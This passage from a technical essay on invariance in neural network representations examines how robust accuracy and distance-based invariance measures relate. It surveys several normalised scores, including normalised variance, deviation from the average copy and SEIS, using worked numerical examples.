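With t transformations, the population distance requires t(t − 1)/2 comparisons between clouds. Five rotations require ten comparisons, but a continuous range of angles has infinitely many pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore introduce a second assumption, called vertices, that A contains two extreme transformations, a⁺ and a⁻, whose output distributions are as far apart as those of any pair. For rotations between 0° and 60°, they use 0° and 60° as the extremes.

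If A is finite, some pair must have the largest distance, so the assumption is always true as stated. The real assumption is that we can name that pair in advance, which the preprint expects people to do from intuition or knowledge of the application. The preprint notes that the assumption is about the embeddings, not the raw data. The two angles furthest apart need not produce the outputs furthest apart.

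Comparing only 0° and 60° can miss the largest distance. If the network in the first table shifts every image in the dataset by the same amounts as the 4, the population distance is 1 between 0° and 60°, but the largest is 5, between 15° and 45°. A less artificial example is a dataset of 0s and 8s rotated from 0° to 180°. A 0 or an 8 looks much the same after a half-turn, so the largest distance is more likely to involve an angle near 90°.

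Wang and colleagues offer only indirect evidence in the preprint. They trained one network on the two extremes with an alignment penalty and another on the worst transformation in A without a penalty. The first did better in four of six settings. This suggests that training on the extremes can work well, though the penalty may also have contributed. The comparison doesn't show that the extremes were the furthest apart.

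Training on the extremes may make the assumption fail, because it leaves out the middle of the range. In another experiment in the preprint, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs at 0° and 60° was 81% accurate at 0° and 79% at 60°, but only 60% at 30°. With an alignment penalty between the two ends, accuracy at 30° rose to 75%, still the lowest of the five rotations. These are accuracies, not distances, but they make it doubtful that the outputs at 0° and 60° were the furthest apart. With only five rotations, a tester can compute all ten pairwise distances instead of relying on the assumption.

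## Why neither property guarantees the other

Robust error depends only on labels, and the per-sample distance depends only on representations, so the two are connected only through the head, which maps representations to labels. An invariant network always has consistent labels. If two rotated copies of a 4 have the same representation, the head computes the same logits for both and therefore predicts the same digit.

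The reverse argument fails at every step.

| Two copies can have the same… | …and still differ in their… | Example |
|---|---|---|
| label | probabilities | The probability of 4 is 0.98 upright and 0.67 at 60° |
| probabilities | logits | 6, 1, 2 and 9, 4, 5 |
| logits | representation | (3, 0) and (3, 60), if the head multiplies the second number by zero |

Equal softmax probabilities guarantee equal logits up to a constant added to all of them, because log p_j − log p_k = z_j − z_k for any two classes j and k. Since the logits can still differ by this constant, *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* defines separate invariance errors for logits and for softmax outputs.

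Two inputs can produce the same logits and still have very different representations. A linear head multiplies the representation by a matrix with one row per class. If the representation has 512 dimensions and there are ten classes, it can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit.

Choosing a later layer for h removes some of these gaps. If h ends at the softmax output, as in the formula Wang and colleagues use, only the gap between labels and probabilities remains, which is still enough to separate robust accuracy from invariance.

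### Right at every angle, different at every angle

Suppose a network's representation has two parts, u and v. The part u contains the ten logits, which are the same for an image at every rotation, and the correct digit's logit is always the largest. The part v is a single number, K times the rotation angle. The head returns u and does not use v.

This network's robust accuracy is 100%. Between 0° and 60°, v changes by 60K, so the per-sample distance is 60 if K = 1 and 60,000 if K = 1,000. It has no upper limit. The population distance is also 60K, because every image's representation shifts by the same amount. (That a change of units can inflate the distance is partly a fault of the distance.)

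v only has to change when the image turns, and the brightness of one pixel near the edge of the digit usually would. v doesn't have to give the exact angle, which a real network couldn't determine because people slant their 4s differently.

Sevetlidis generalizes this example. The construction starts with any representation h and its head c, and appends any extra quantity q(x) to the representation, giving h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)). It then replaces c with a new head c′, which ignores q(x) and applies c to h(x). The output c′(h′(x)) equals c(h(x)) for every input x, rotated or not. The old and new models therefore have the same accuracy, robust accuracy, label consistency and loss, and no test of outputs alone can distinguish them. But if q changes under rotation, the new representation isn't invariant, even if the old one was.

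Sevetlidis fixes a class of admissible pairs (h, c) and groups together the pairs that produce the same predictor, calling each group a fiber. The predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when the property has the same value for every pair in a fiber. We can then assign that value to the predictor itself. If two pairs in a fiber have different values, someone who sees only the predictions cannot tell which pair produced them.

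The theorem is almost a restatement of the definition of "determined", but it is useful in practice because it shows that the answer depends on which pairs we admit. For example, if we admit only heads that never map two different representations to the same output, then equal outputs imply equal representations, and we can check invariance from the outputs alone.

That condition is very strict if the output is a label. A ten-class network could then use at most ten representations, one for each label, which is an extreme form of class collapse (all inputs of one class receive nearly the same representation). The condition is easier to satisfy if the output is a list of probabilities, but then it helps only with exact invariance. A head that shrinks one coordinate by a factor of 1,000 can still give different representations different outputs, yet that coordinate can move 1,000 times as far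 as the output does.

Forbidding extra coordinates doesn't solve the problem either, because a network can carry unused information in the coordinates it already has. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every combination of weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. The hidden layer may carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, even mixed in with the relevant parts, as long as the output weights cancel them. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

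### The construction on photographs

Sevetlidis applied the construction to classifiers for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a similar collection of photographs at higher resolution. The representation was the 512 numbers just before the final linear layer. He appended 128 numbers from a separate component he had trained to encode which transformation an image had undergone: a horizontal flip, a colour change, a crop or a rotation.

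He then measured how well a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation, could identify the transformation. He also measured the relative distance, which is how far the representation moved under a transformation divided by the length of the original representation, averaged over images.

| | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy, before and after | 93.1% | 76.4% |
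| Predicted labels that changed | 0 | 0 |
| Probe accuracy before | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Probe accuracy after | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| Probe accuracy with 128 random numbers instead | 59.4% | 56.9% |
| Rise in relative distance: flip | 0.077 | 0.112 |
| Rise in relative distance: colour change | 0.154 | 0.230 |
| Rise in relative distance: crop | 0.138 | 0.231 |
| Rise in relative distance: rotation | 0.054 | 0.120 |

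He also reports the increases in distance as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across images. On CIFAR-10, d ranged from 0.51 for flips to 1.18 for crops, and on STL-10 it ranged from 0.92 to 2.30. Values this large mean the distance rose fairly consistently across images.

The zeros in the table follow from the algebra, and Sevetlidis treats them as a check on his code. The rises are also unsurprising, given what he trained the extra numbers to encode. The experiment is best read as a worked example of how two standard measurements of invariance can change substantially while every prediction stays the same. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such representations.

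Appending a colour histogram, which records how much of each colour an image contains, had a less expected effect. On CIFAR-10 it raised the relative distance by 0.135 for colour changes but lowered it by 0.037 for rotations. Rotation hardly affects the colours in an image, so the histogram probably added more to the length of the representation than to its movement. Depending on what one appends, the representation can therefore score as more or less invariant than the original while the predictions stay the same.

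### Invariant and wrong

A network that ignores its input and always outputs "4" is perfectly invariant. Its representation is the same for every image at every rotation, so the per-sample and population distances are both zero. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

Training can drift towards this network unintentionally. Wang and colleagues note that a heavy enough penalty on the distance between copies pushes a model towards the trivial solution of giving every sample the same embedding. This is partly why they chose the penalty's weight based on robust accuracy.

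Less extreme networks can have the same problem. Suppose the representation is only the average brightness of the image. Rotation barely changes this as long as the digit stays in the frame, but many 4s and 7s have the same average brightness, so no head could separate them. Even when an invariant representation contains everything the task needs, a badly trained head can still make errors.

What exact invariance does guarantee is that transformations add no errors. If h(a(x)) = h(x) for every a in A, the predicted label is the same for every copy. Either all of them are wrong or none is, so the maximum in the definition of robust error equals its value for the unchanged image. Averaging over images gives

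R_A = clean error,

whatever the clean error is. The shift-proof version of XCiT, which was exactly as accurate under the worst whole-pixel shift as on the original photographs, illustrates the equality.

A population distance of zero doesn't give even this guarantee. Suppose a two-class network outputs the logits (1, 0) for an upright 4 and (0, 1) for an upright 9, and rotating the digits swaps the two outputs. The set of outputs is the same before and after rotation, so the population distance is zero. But the network labels both digits correctly when upright and wrongly when rotated, so its clean accuracy is 100% and its robust accuracy is zero.

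### How far the logits can move

Few networks are exactly invariant, so it is useful to know how far a transformation can move the logits without making a correct label wrong. For an image that the network labels correctly, the margin m is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits. If a transformation moves every logit by less than m/2, the label stays correct.

To prove this, let z_y be the logit of the correct class before the transformation. After the transformation, that logit is still above z_y − m/2. Every other logit started at z_y − m or lower, so it is still below z_y − m/2.

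The upright image of a 4 has logits 6, 1 and 2. The margin is 4, so the label can't change if each logit moves by less than 2. Turning the image by 60° lowers the first logit by 3, which exceeds this limit, but the label stays the same because the other two logits don't move. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Its threshold can't be any higher, because the logits 6 and 2 would tie if each moved by 2 towards the other.

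The same reasoning connects the per-sample distance to robust error. The correct class's lead over any other class changes by at most the sum of the two logits' movements, and that sum is at most the ℓ₁ distance between the two lists of logits. If A includes the unchanged image, no copy is further than Δ(x) from the original. An image whose margin m(x) exceeds Δ(x) therefore keeps its correct label under every transformation in A, which gives

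R_A ≤ the share of images with m(x) ≤ Δ(x).

Images that the network already mislabels when upright have a margin of zero or less, so they count towards the share.

Inferring robustness from invariance requires knowing the margins as well as the distances. Suppose the logits are 2.01 for the correct class and 2.00 for another. Lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 flips the label, although the ℓ₁ distance is only 0.02. If every image had such a small margin, robust accuracy could be zero even with an average distance of 0.02.

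If we measure the distance at an earlier layer, whether the label changes also depends on the head's weights. For a linear head, when the representation moves a Euclidean distance d, the lead of class y over class k changes by at most ‖w_y − w_k‖₂ d, where w_y and w_k are the two classes' weight rows. If the difference between these rows is large, even a small movement can produce a wrong label.

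Robust accuracy gives no similar bound on invariance. The network with the part v has perfect robust accuracy, and no logit margin, however large, limits how far v moves.

### Do trained networks carry information they don't use?

One could object that v is artificial. Keeping a number that the head multiplies by zero does not help training, so real networks may not contain one.

Some theory supports this. Braun and colleagues show that, among all the weights that solve a task in a two-layer linear network, those with the smallest sum of squares pass on none of the irrelevant parts of the input. Many training methods favour small weights. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) reports a related effect in a classifier of digits partly covered by clutter. As training allowed the weights to store less information about the data, the representation contained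 less information about the clutter but no less about the digit.

Measurements suggest that this tendency is real but usually incomplete. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) studied a network that had to report a target's direction and ignore the distractors around it. The deeper layers held less information about irrelevant features, but a simple classifier could still recover some of it there, especially the direction of the distractors. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared networks that predict named concepts and then a label. Only those with an explicit penalty on irrelevant information removed it consistently.

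Sevetlidis found further evidence in the networks before he appended anything to them. If their features had been invariant to all four transformations, the probe's accuracy would have been no more than about 25%, the level expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10 it was 59.5%. He also trained networks to recognise objects in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a probe identified a picture's style with 94.9% accuracy. However, the PACS networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the style information may have come from that earlier training.

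Networks with similar accuracy can also differ in how much they retain. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds against water or land backgrounds, Sevetlidis compared several training methods after matching their validation accuracy and loss as closely as he could.

| Training | Test accuracy | Probe accuracy for background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 0.39 |
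| Narrow bottleneck layer | 88.3% | 82.1% | 0.28 |
| Variational bottleneck (adds noise and penalises information) | 88.8% | 85.5% | 0.44 |

The distances vary by about 0.1 between training runs, so their exact order is uncertain. Still, the variational bottleneck reduced the information about the background without reducing the average distance under transformation. Removing one kind of irrelevant information doesn't necessarily make a network more invariant to something else.

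Even if we grant the objection, robust accuracy doesn't imply invariance. A network with no unused information could still have a score for 4 that falls from 6 to 3 as the digit tilts. The head uses that score, so training pressure against unused information wouldn't remove the variation. The objection rules out only representations that vary while the logits stay fixed, so the probabilities can still vary while the label stays the same.

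How much a particular network's representation changes under rotation, and at which layers, therefore has to be measured. It cannot be inferred from the network's accuracy or from the general tendency of training towards compact representations.

### Do ignored differences do any harm?

A defender of robust accuracy could instead accept that the differences exist but argue that they are harmless because the head ignores them. This is correct for a network that nobody will modify. The two models in Sevetlidis's construction give the same output for every input, so no change in the inputs can make one perform worse than the other.

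Differences that a network's head ignores can still matter, because people modify networks. A new head may respond to them. Changes to the existing weights can have a similar effect, as Braun and colleagues showed on MNIST. They inserted hidden neurons that responded to the image but had outgoing weights of zero, so the network's output stayed the same. Adding noise to the images hurt the expanded network no more than the original, but when they added noise to the weights, the expanded network's test error rose faster.

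Noise turns zero weights into small non-zero ones, so the extra neurons now affect the head's output. In the example with K = 1,000, v reaches 60,000 at 60°. An error of 0.0001 in the weight on v would shift a logit by 6, which is more than the margin of the upright 4.

Further training also changes weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that networks often use several separate mechanisms for what should be one regularity, and that these mechanisms interfere with one another. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how this affects a network that has to keep learning.

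One of their tasks was to compute |x|, which is the same for x and −x. They built a network by hand in which one neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the next layer adds the two. From that layer on, x and −x have the same representation, so the network is invariant to a change of sign. They compared it with networks that had learned |x| from examples.

They then trained both kinds further on positive inputs only, moving the target slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, 20 times. Afterwards the hand-built networks still computed |x| on the negative inputs much more accurately than the others. The hand-built networks forgot more when the slope changed in one jump, and they lost their advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave without the symmetry of |x|.

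A second experiment is closer to the unused coordinate. Lehman and Stanley took small networks that draw pictures and added neurons with outgoing weights near zero, which left the pictures unchanged. They then retrained each network repeatedly on one region of its picture. The more neurons they had added, the more the rest of the picture deteriorated. But the added neurons could learn during the retraining, so the harm may have come from the spare capacity rather than from anything the neurons already represented.

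Ignored information can also be useful, so removing it can do harm. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) examined networks trained without labels, using a linear head that people usually discard after training. It isolated the part of the features that the head ignored completely. On every dataset tested except ImageNet, this part worked better for new classification tasks than the head's output.

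Whether an ignored difference is harmful, useful or irrelevant therefore depends on how the network is used next. None of these experiments compared two classifiers with identical predictions but different sensitivity to rotation after retraining both on a new task. That comparison would show how much ignoring the rotation angle matters in practice.

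## Problems with measuring invariance by distance, and normalised measures

A tester can measure how far a representation moves by transforming an image, subtracting the original image's representation vector from the transformed image's, and reporting the size of the difference. That number also depends on the layer's units, its coordinates, the choice of transformations and how the tester combines results. Several papers therefore divide it by another quantity, usually the distance between the representations of different images. This solves only some of the problems below.

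### Units

The imaginary network gave the upright 4 the logits 6, 1, 2 and the 4 at 60° the logits 3, 1, 2, so the ℓ₁ distance between the two outputs is 3. Multiplying all the logits by 10 increases the distance to 30 but doesn't change any label, because the largest logit in each output is still the largest.

Wang and colleagues replace their own population distance with a different score because its values "are not bounded". That objection is fair for logits and hidden features, but their formula uses softmax outputs, which can't be more than 2 apart in ℓ₁ distance. The Wasserstein distance, when computed with ℓ₁ distance, is an average of such distances, so it can't exceed 2 either. Dividing it by 2 would have given a score between 0 and 1.

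A bounded distance can still depend on the scale of the logits. The softmax outputs for the two 4s are 0.62 apart. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces this distance to about 0.0001, because both probabilities of a 4 are then almost exactly 1. The network now looks ten times less invariant at the logits but nearly 7,000 times more invariant at the softmax output.

Rescaling the features at a hidden layer can leave even the output probabilities unchanged. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* gives the example of multiplying the features by a constant c and dividing the head by c. The outputs stay the same, but every distance between features grows by a factor of c.

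Ordinary training also produces activations with different scales. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* reports much lower variances in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, and lower variances in networks trained on MNIST than in networks trained on CIFAR-10. A raw distance of 5 at one layer and 50 at another is therefore weak evidence of which layer is more invariant.

### Coordinates

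Dividing by a typical distance corrects for rescaling all coordinates by the same factor, but not for rescaling them by different factors. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, where the first depends on the digit and the second on its slant. An upright 4 is at (0, 0), the same 4 after a rotation is at (0, 2), and an upright 7 is at (4, 0). The rotated 4 is closer to the upright 4 than the 7 is.

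Suppose we now multiply the second coordinate by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on it by 10. The network's outputs don't change, but the rotated 4 is now 20 away from the upright one, while the 7 is still 4 away.

More generally, replacing the representation h with Dh and the next layer's weights W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, doesn't change the network's function, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted such matrices into two small trained networks and compared the representations of different images before and after.

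| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, stronger distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels that stayed the same | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average change in cosine similarity | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In the last column, where D stretches some directions 20 times as much as others, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of images.

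An overlap of 0.72 means that about 16% of the neighbours in each list changed, although Cain interprets it as roughly 28%. The overlap is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list, so two lists of ten with an index of 0.72 share about 8.4 neighbours. This is still a considerable change for a network that computes the same function.

The experiments compared different images rather than transformed copies of one image, so they don't measure how much an invariance score would change. Cain also chose the distortions by hand, and networks trained in the ordinary way may differ less. The results do show that the problem extends to nearest neighbours, which Wang and colleagues' proposed retrieval test relies on.

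Many language models normalise their representations between layers, which rules out matrices that stretch some directions more than others but still allows rotations. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) applied such rotations to five language models to test a component count, the number of directions that parallel analysis selects as important. Parallel analysis compares the data with a copy in which each coordinate is shuffled separately, so its result can depend on the choice of coordinates.

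In one control, 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed, although the variances along the data's main directions stayed exactly the same. Karasan then used the selected directions to decide whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. The rotations changed a median of 26% of these decisions, while rerunning the procedure with new random numbers changed none of 1,200. Scores based only on quantities unaffected by rotation stayed the same and distinguished the texts about equally well.

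The same problem affects the ℓ₁ distance, which also treats each coordinate separately, though Karasan didn't study invariance scores. If two representations differ by (1, 0), their ℓ₁ distance is 1. Rotating the coordinates by 45° turns that difference into (0.71, 0.71), and the ℓ₁ distance becomes 1.41. With 512 coordinates, a rotation can change an ℓ₁ distance by a factor of up to √512, or about 23. Rotations don't change the Euclidean distance.

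For more general matrices, Cain suggests whitening the representation first, which rescales it until it varies equally in every direction. If Σ is the average of hhᵀ over the data, whitening multiplies each h by Σ^(−1/2). The squared distance between two representations that differ by v is then

vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v.

Replacing h by Dh turns v into Dv and Σ into DΣDᵀ, and the two changes cancel.

Whitening would cancel the factor K in the earlier network whose coordinate v recorded K times the angle. Because v is zero for every upright image, Σ would have no inverse if it were computed from upright images alone, so the tester would have to include rotated ones. But whitening also magnifies movement in directions where the data hardly vary. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified movement in the least variable direction about 49 times as much as movement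 in the most variable one. If the least variable direction contains mostly noise, that noise can dominate the distance.

### Collapse

The earlier network that always outputs "4" has a distance of zero, but its low accuracy reveals the problem. The problem is harder to notice when a network maps all images to nearly, but not exactly, the same representation. Suppose a network puts all MNIST images about 0.01 apart, and rotation moves each image by 0.01. Rotating a 4 then changes its representation about as much as replacing it with a 7 would, even though a distance of 0.01 looks negligible.

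Dividing the movement by the distance between images gives 1 here, which correctly suggests that the network is not particularly invariant. Complete collapse gives 0/0, so the tester needs a rule for that case. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* assigns a value of 1 to an activation (a single number in a layer's output) that never changes, on the grounds that the network can't use it for anything.

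### Extremes and averages

Suppose two networks are tested on 1,000 images. In the first, every image has a per-sample distance of 1. In the second, 990 images have a distance of 0 and the other ten have a distance of 100. The average is 1 for both networks, so it doesn't reflect the ten failures. The maximum is 1 for the first network and 100 for the second, so it doesn't reflect the 990 images with a distance of 0. The 95th percentile is also misleading, because it is 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, despite the second network's ten failures.

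It is therefore safer to show the whole distribution, as Hernández-García and colleagues did for each layer of their network.

The maximum also depends on how many transformations the tester tries. If random rotations move an image by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10, the largest of n movements is on average 10n/(n + 1), which is 8.3 for five rotations and 9.8 for fifty. Two testers could get different scores for the same network just because one had more computing time.

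The average movement is 5 in both cases. An average can be estimated from fairly little data. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, a score from 24 images and 24 transformations was within 10.6% of the score from 2,304 of each, and using 385 of each reduced the difference to 1.5%. But a tester can lower an average by adding mild transformations, such as many rotations of one or two degrees, without making the network any more invariant to a 60° rotation.

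### Layers that disagree

The earlier network with the part v had invariant logits but not an invariant representation, because its head ignored v. A head can also use every coordinate and still cancel the variation. In an example from *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, the input is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the transformation swaps them. The first stage computes (2x, y), and the second turns a pair (a, b) into (a + 2b)/4, so the output is (x + y)/2. For the inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1), the first stage gives (2, 3) and (6, 1), which are 6 apart in ℓ₁ distance, but the output is 2 for both.

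Exact invariance at one layer carries over to every later layer, but approximate invariance may not. If a coordinate changes by 0.01 and the next layer multiplies it by 1,000, that layer's output changes by 10.

The same paper found that untrained networks had less invariant hidden features than trained ones but more invariant softmax outputs, probably because an untrained network's output hardly changes with the input. A single score for the whole network would hide this difference between layers, so most of the measures below score each layer separately.

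### Blank corners and changed labels

Rotating a square photograph by 45° inside its original frame leaves about 17% of the frame empty. If the software fills the gaps with black, the network's input contains four black triangles that weren't in the photograph. Some of the measured distance may then come from the triangles rather than the rotation.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* deals with this by placing a circular mask over every image, including the upright ones. The mask removes about 21% of the square, but the remaining disc fills the same area at every angle. The mask doesn't prevent the slight blurring that occurs when software estimates pixel values between the original grid points. Rotating by multiples of 90° avoids both problems.

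Digits with black backgrounds have no visible corners, but shifting or enlarging them can cause a similar problem. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* notes that if digits are always centred, activations near the border may be the same for all the original images. A shift then moves part of a digit into the border and changes those activations. The normalised measure divides by their variation between original images, which is zero, so the result is infinite.

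Large rotations also bring back the problem of 6s turning into 9s, so *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* removed all the 9s from its rotated MNIST data. This makes the remaining scores easier to interpret but leaves the 9s untested. Normalising the distance wouldn't have helped, because the problem comes from the choice of A.

### Comparing a copy with other images

Hernández-García and colleagues define an invariance score for an image x at a given layer:

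σ(x) = 1 − d(x, a(x)) / [ (1/N) Σ_j d(x, x_j) ].

Here d(x, a(x)) is the average squared difference between the activations for the image x and its transformed copy a(x). The denominator is the average of d between x and each of the N images in the dataset. The score was calculated for 10,000 test images, using five random transformations.

If the squared distance from the original image's representation is 2 for the transformed copy and averages 10 for other images, the score is 0.8. A perfectly invariant layer scores 1. A score of 0 means that the transformation moves the representation as far as replacing the image with a typical different one would. The score has no lower limit, so a squared distance of 15 for the transformed copy would give −0.5.

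Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies both squared distances by 100, so the score doesn't change. The score also detects near-collapse, but it doesn't solve the problem of unequal stretching. In the example with the slant coordinate, the rotated 4 has a squared distance of 4 from the upright 4. Suppose other upright images have an average squared distance of 16 and, like the upright 4, a slant of zero. The score is then 0.75. Multiplying the slant coordinate by 10 lowers the score to −24, and dividing the coordinate by 10 raises the score to 0.9975. If the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate, all three networks compute the same function.

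The mix of classes also affects the score. Suppose a rotated 4 has a squared distance of 2 from the original, while other 4s average 1 and other digits average 20. If a tenth of the images are 4s, the denominator is 18.1 and the score is 0.89, which is high even though the rotated copy is further from the original than other 4s are on average. Averaging over 4s alone would give a score of −1.

### Comparing two variances

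*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* applies a similar idea to one activation at a time. It arranges the activation's values in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation, as in this invented example:

| | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Image 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The transformation variance, TV, is the average variance within a row. Every row here has a variance of 1, so TV = 1. The sample variance, SV, is the average variance within a column, which is 16. The normalised variance is

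NV = TV / SV = 1/16, or about 0.06.

A value of 0 means exact invariance. A value below 1 means the activation varies less between transformations than between images. To score a whole layer, the paper averages the values for its activations. For a convolutional layer, it averages TV and SV separately over all positions in the image before dividing, because ratios at individual positions can vary widely.

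An alternative version replaces each variance with the average distance between pairs of values. The paper introduces this version because variance measures deviation from a single mean, which describes an activation poorly if its values form separate groups, for example because the activation responds to only some classes. With squared distances, the two versions are essentially equivalent.

The ratio also detects the lack of invariance in the microscope slide example, where the population distance is zero. An activation that encodes the angle of the longest cell varies as much when one slide turns through every angle as it does between slides, so its NV is about 1. But if a dataset already contains every orientation equally often, the sample variance includes the effect of rotation. NV then can't rise much above 1 for any activation, so it can't distinguish degrees of poor invariance as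 well as it does on upright images.

NV divides each activation's variance under transformation by its variance between images, so stretching one coordinate doesn't affect it, but mixing coordinates does. Suppose activation u has a variance of 4 between images and doesn't respond to image rotation, while activation s has a variance of 1 between images and 4 between rotations of an image. Their ratios are 0 and 4, with an average of 2. If u and s are uncorrelated, rotating the coordinate system by 45° gives two activations that each have a variance of 2.5 between images and 2 between rotations of an image. Both ratios are then 0.8, so the average falls from 2 to 0.8.

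A network's own coordinates are special in the many layers that apply an operation to each activation separately, such as setting negative values to zero, because rotating the coordinates before that step would usually change the function. This is a good reason to examine individual activations there. But a later linear layer can use the same information from any mixture of the activations, so the layer average still depends on how the network happens to divide information between them.

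### Deviation from the average copy

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* avoids treating the upright image as the original. It takes all the transformed copies of an image, averages their representations, and measures how far each copy is from that average. With G for the set of transformations and S for the set of images, the score is

E = (1/M) · (1/(|S||G|)) Σ_x Σ_g ‖h(g(x)) − ĥ(x)‖₂, where ĥ(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g h(g(x)).

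M is the average distance between the representations of different images. Lower scores mean more invariance.

The five vectors in the earlier distance table, (2, 1), (4, 1), (3, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 1), have an average of (2, 1.4). Their average distance from it is 1.35. If different images are typically 5 apart, the score for this image is 1.35 / 5 = 0.27.

The five rotations can illustrate the arithmetic, but the definition requires G to be a group, such as the eight rotations by multiples of 45°. The average is then the same whichever of an image's eight rotated copies we start from. The requirement also excludes changes of background, which no known group describes, and changes of size, which the paper doesn't treat as a group.

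The softmax version replaces the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and doesn't divide by M. We compare each copy's output with an average that includes it, so the score can't exceed log |G|, or about 2.1 for eight rotations. Another version in the paper uses cosine similarity and divides by the average similarity between images. It is less reliable because that average can be close to zero, which makes the ratio very large, or negative, which reverses its meaning.

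All these ratios can improve either because the copies of an image move closer together or because different images move further apart. For example, if copies are 1 away from their average and different images are 4 apart, the score is 0.25. Either halving the first distance or doubling the second lowers the score to 0.125. Publishing the numerator and denominator separately would show which happened.

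The table below compares the distances and ratios discussed so far when we change a layer's coordinates and adjust the next layer's weights to keep the network's function the same.

| Measure | Every coordinate × 10 | Coordinate system rotated | One coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ℓ₁ distance | × 10 | can change | can change |
| Largest Euclidean distance | × 10 | same | can change |
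| Score of Hernández-García and colleagues | same | same | can change |
| Normalised variance, averaged over the layer | same | can change | same |
| Deviation from the average copy (Euclidean) | same | same | can change |
| Euclidean distance after whitening | same | same | same |

A tester could whiten the representation and then calculate one of the two Euclidean ratios, which would combine the advantages of both steps, but whitening could still magnify noise.

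### Comparing a transformation with noise

Another measure compares how far a representation moves under a transformation with how far it moves under an unrelated disturbance. The transformations here are small, smooth deformations of the image, called diffeomorphisms. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, motivates them by noting that the exact position of a feature might not matter for recognising an object.

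Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measure a network's stability under deformations relative to its stability under generic transformations. With random noise as the generic transformation, we can write such a ratio as

R = average of ‖h(τ(x)) − h(x)‖² / average of ‖h(x + η) − h(x)‖²,

where τ is a random deformation and η is random noise that changes the pixels by about the same amount. If R is well below 1, the network tolerates deformations better than equally large changes of no particular kind.

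The paper draws its deformations from a maximum-entropy distribution, which is as random as possible for a given size, so the average describes typical deformations of that size rather than a few chosen by hand. The choice of denominator mattered, because the relative measure, unlike the absolute one, was closely related to test error.

The ratio has a weakness, because greater sensitivity to noise improves it. If a deformation moves the representation by a squared distance of 1 and noise moves it by 10, R is 0.1. A second network that responds identically to deformations but moves by a squared distance of 100 under noise has an R of 0.01, although it is no more invariant to deformations. The comparison with noise is also less suitable for large rotations, because turning a digit by 60° changes many pixels completely, and noise of the same size could make the digit unreadable.

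### Lost or re-encoded information

A large distance can mean that a rotation has destroyed the information in a representation, or that it has moved the same information to other coordinates. The distance can be the same in both cases, but a new head could recover the information only in the second.

*SEIS* tries to tell the two apart by giving each layer an equivariance score and an invariance score. It works in four steps:

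1. Run a batch of images through the network twice, once in the original form and once transformed.
2. Arrange each set of activations in a matrix with one row per position in the image. Each combination of an image and a channel (a type of feature that the layer computes at every position) gives one column.
3. Reduce each matrix to the main directions that account for 99% of its variance.
4. Use canonical correlation analysis to find matching patterns. This method finds a weighted sum w₁ of the original rows and a weighted sum v₁ of the transformed rows with the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to r pairs.

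The two scores are

S_equiv = (1/r) Σ_i ρ_i and S_inv = (1/r) Σ_i ρ_i |cos(w_i, v_i)|.

If a linear map can recover the information, the correlations are high and so is S_equiv. S_inv is high only if the matching patterns also use the same positions in the image. A high S_equiv with a low S_inv therefore suggests that the layer has moved the information rather than lost it.

The paper tested this by directly transforming activations from one convolutional layer, so that the correct answer was known. Unchanged activations scored close to 1 on both S_inv and S_equiv. Shifts, rotations and changes of size kept S_equiv above 0.85 but sharply lowered S_inv. Random activations scored near zero on both.

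S_inv is the less reliable of the two. As printed, its formula compares w_i and v_i after step 3 has expressed them in two different reduced coordinate systems, which may not have the same number of coordinates. A tester needs to convert w_i and v_i back to image positions first. Otherwise, an exchange of two positions could score as perfectly invariant.

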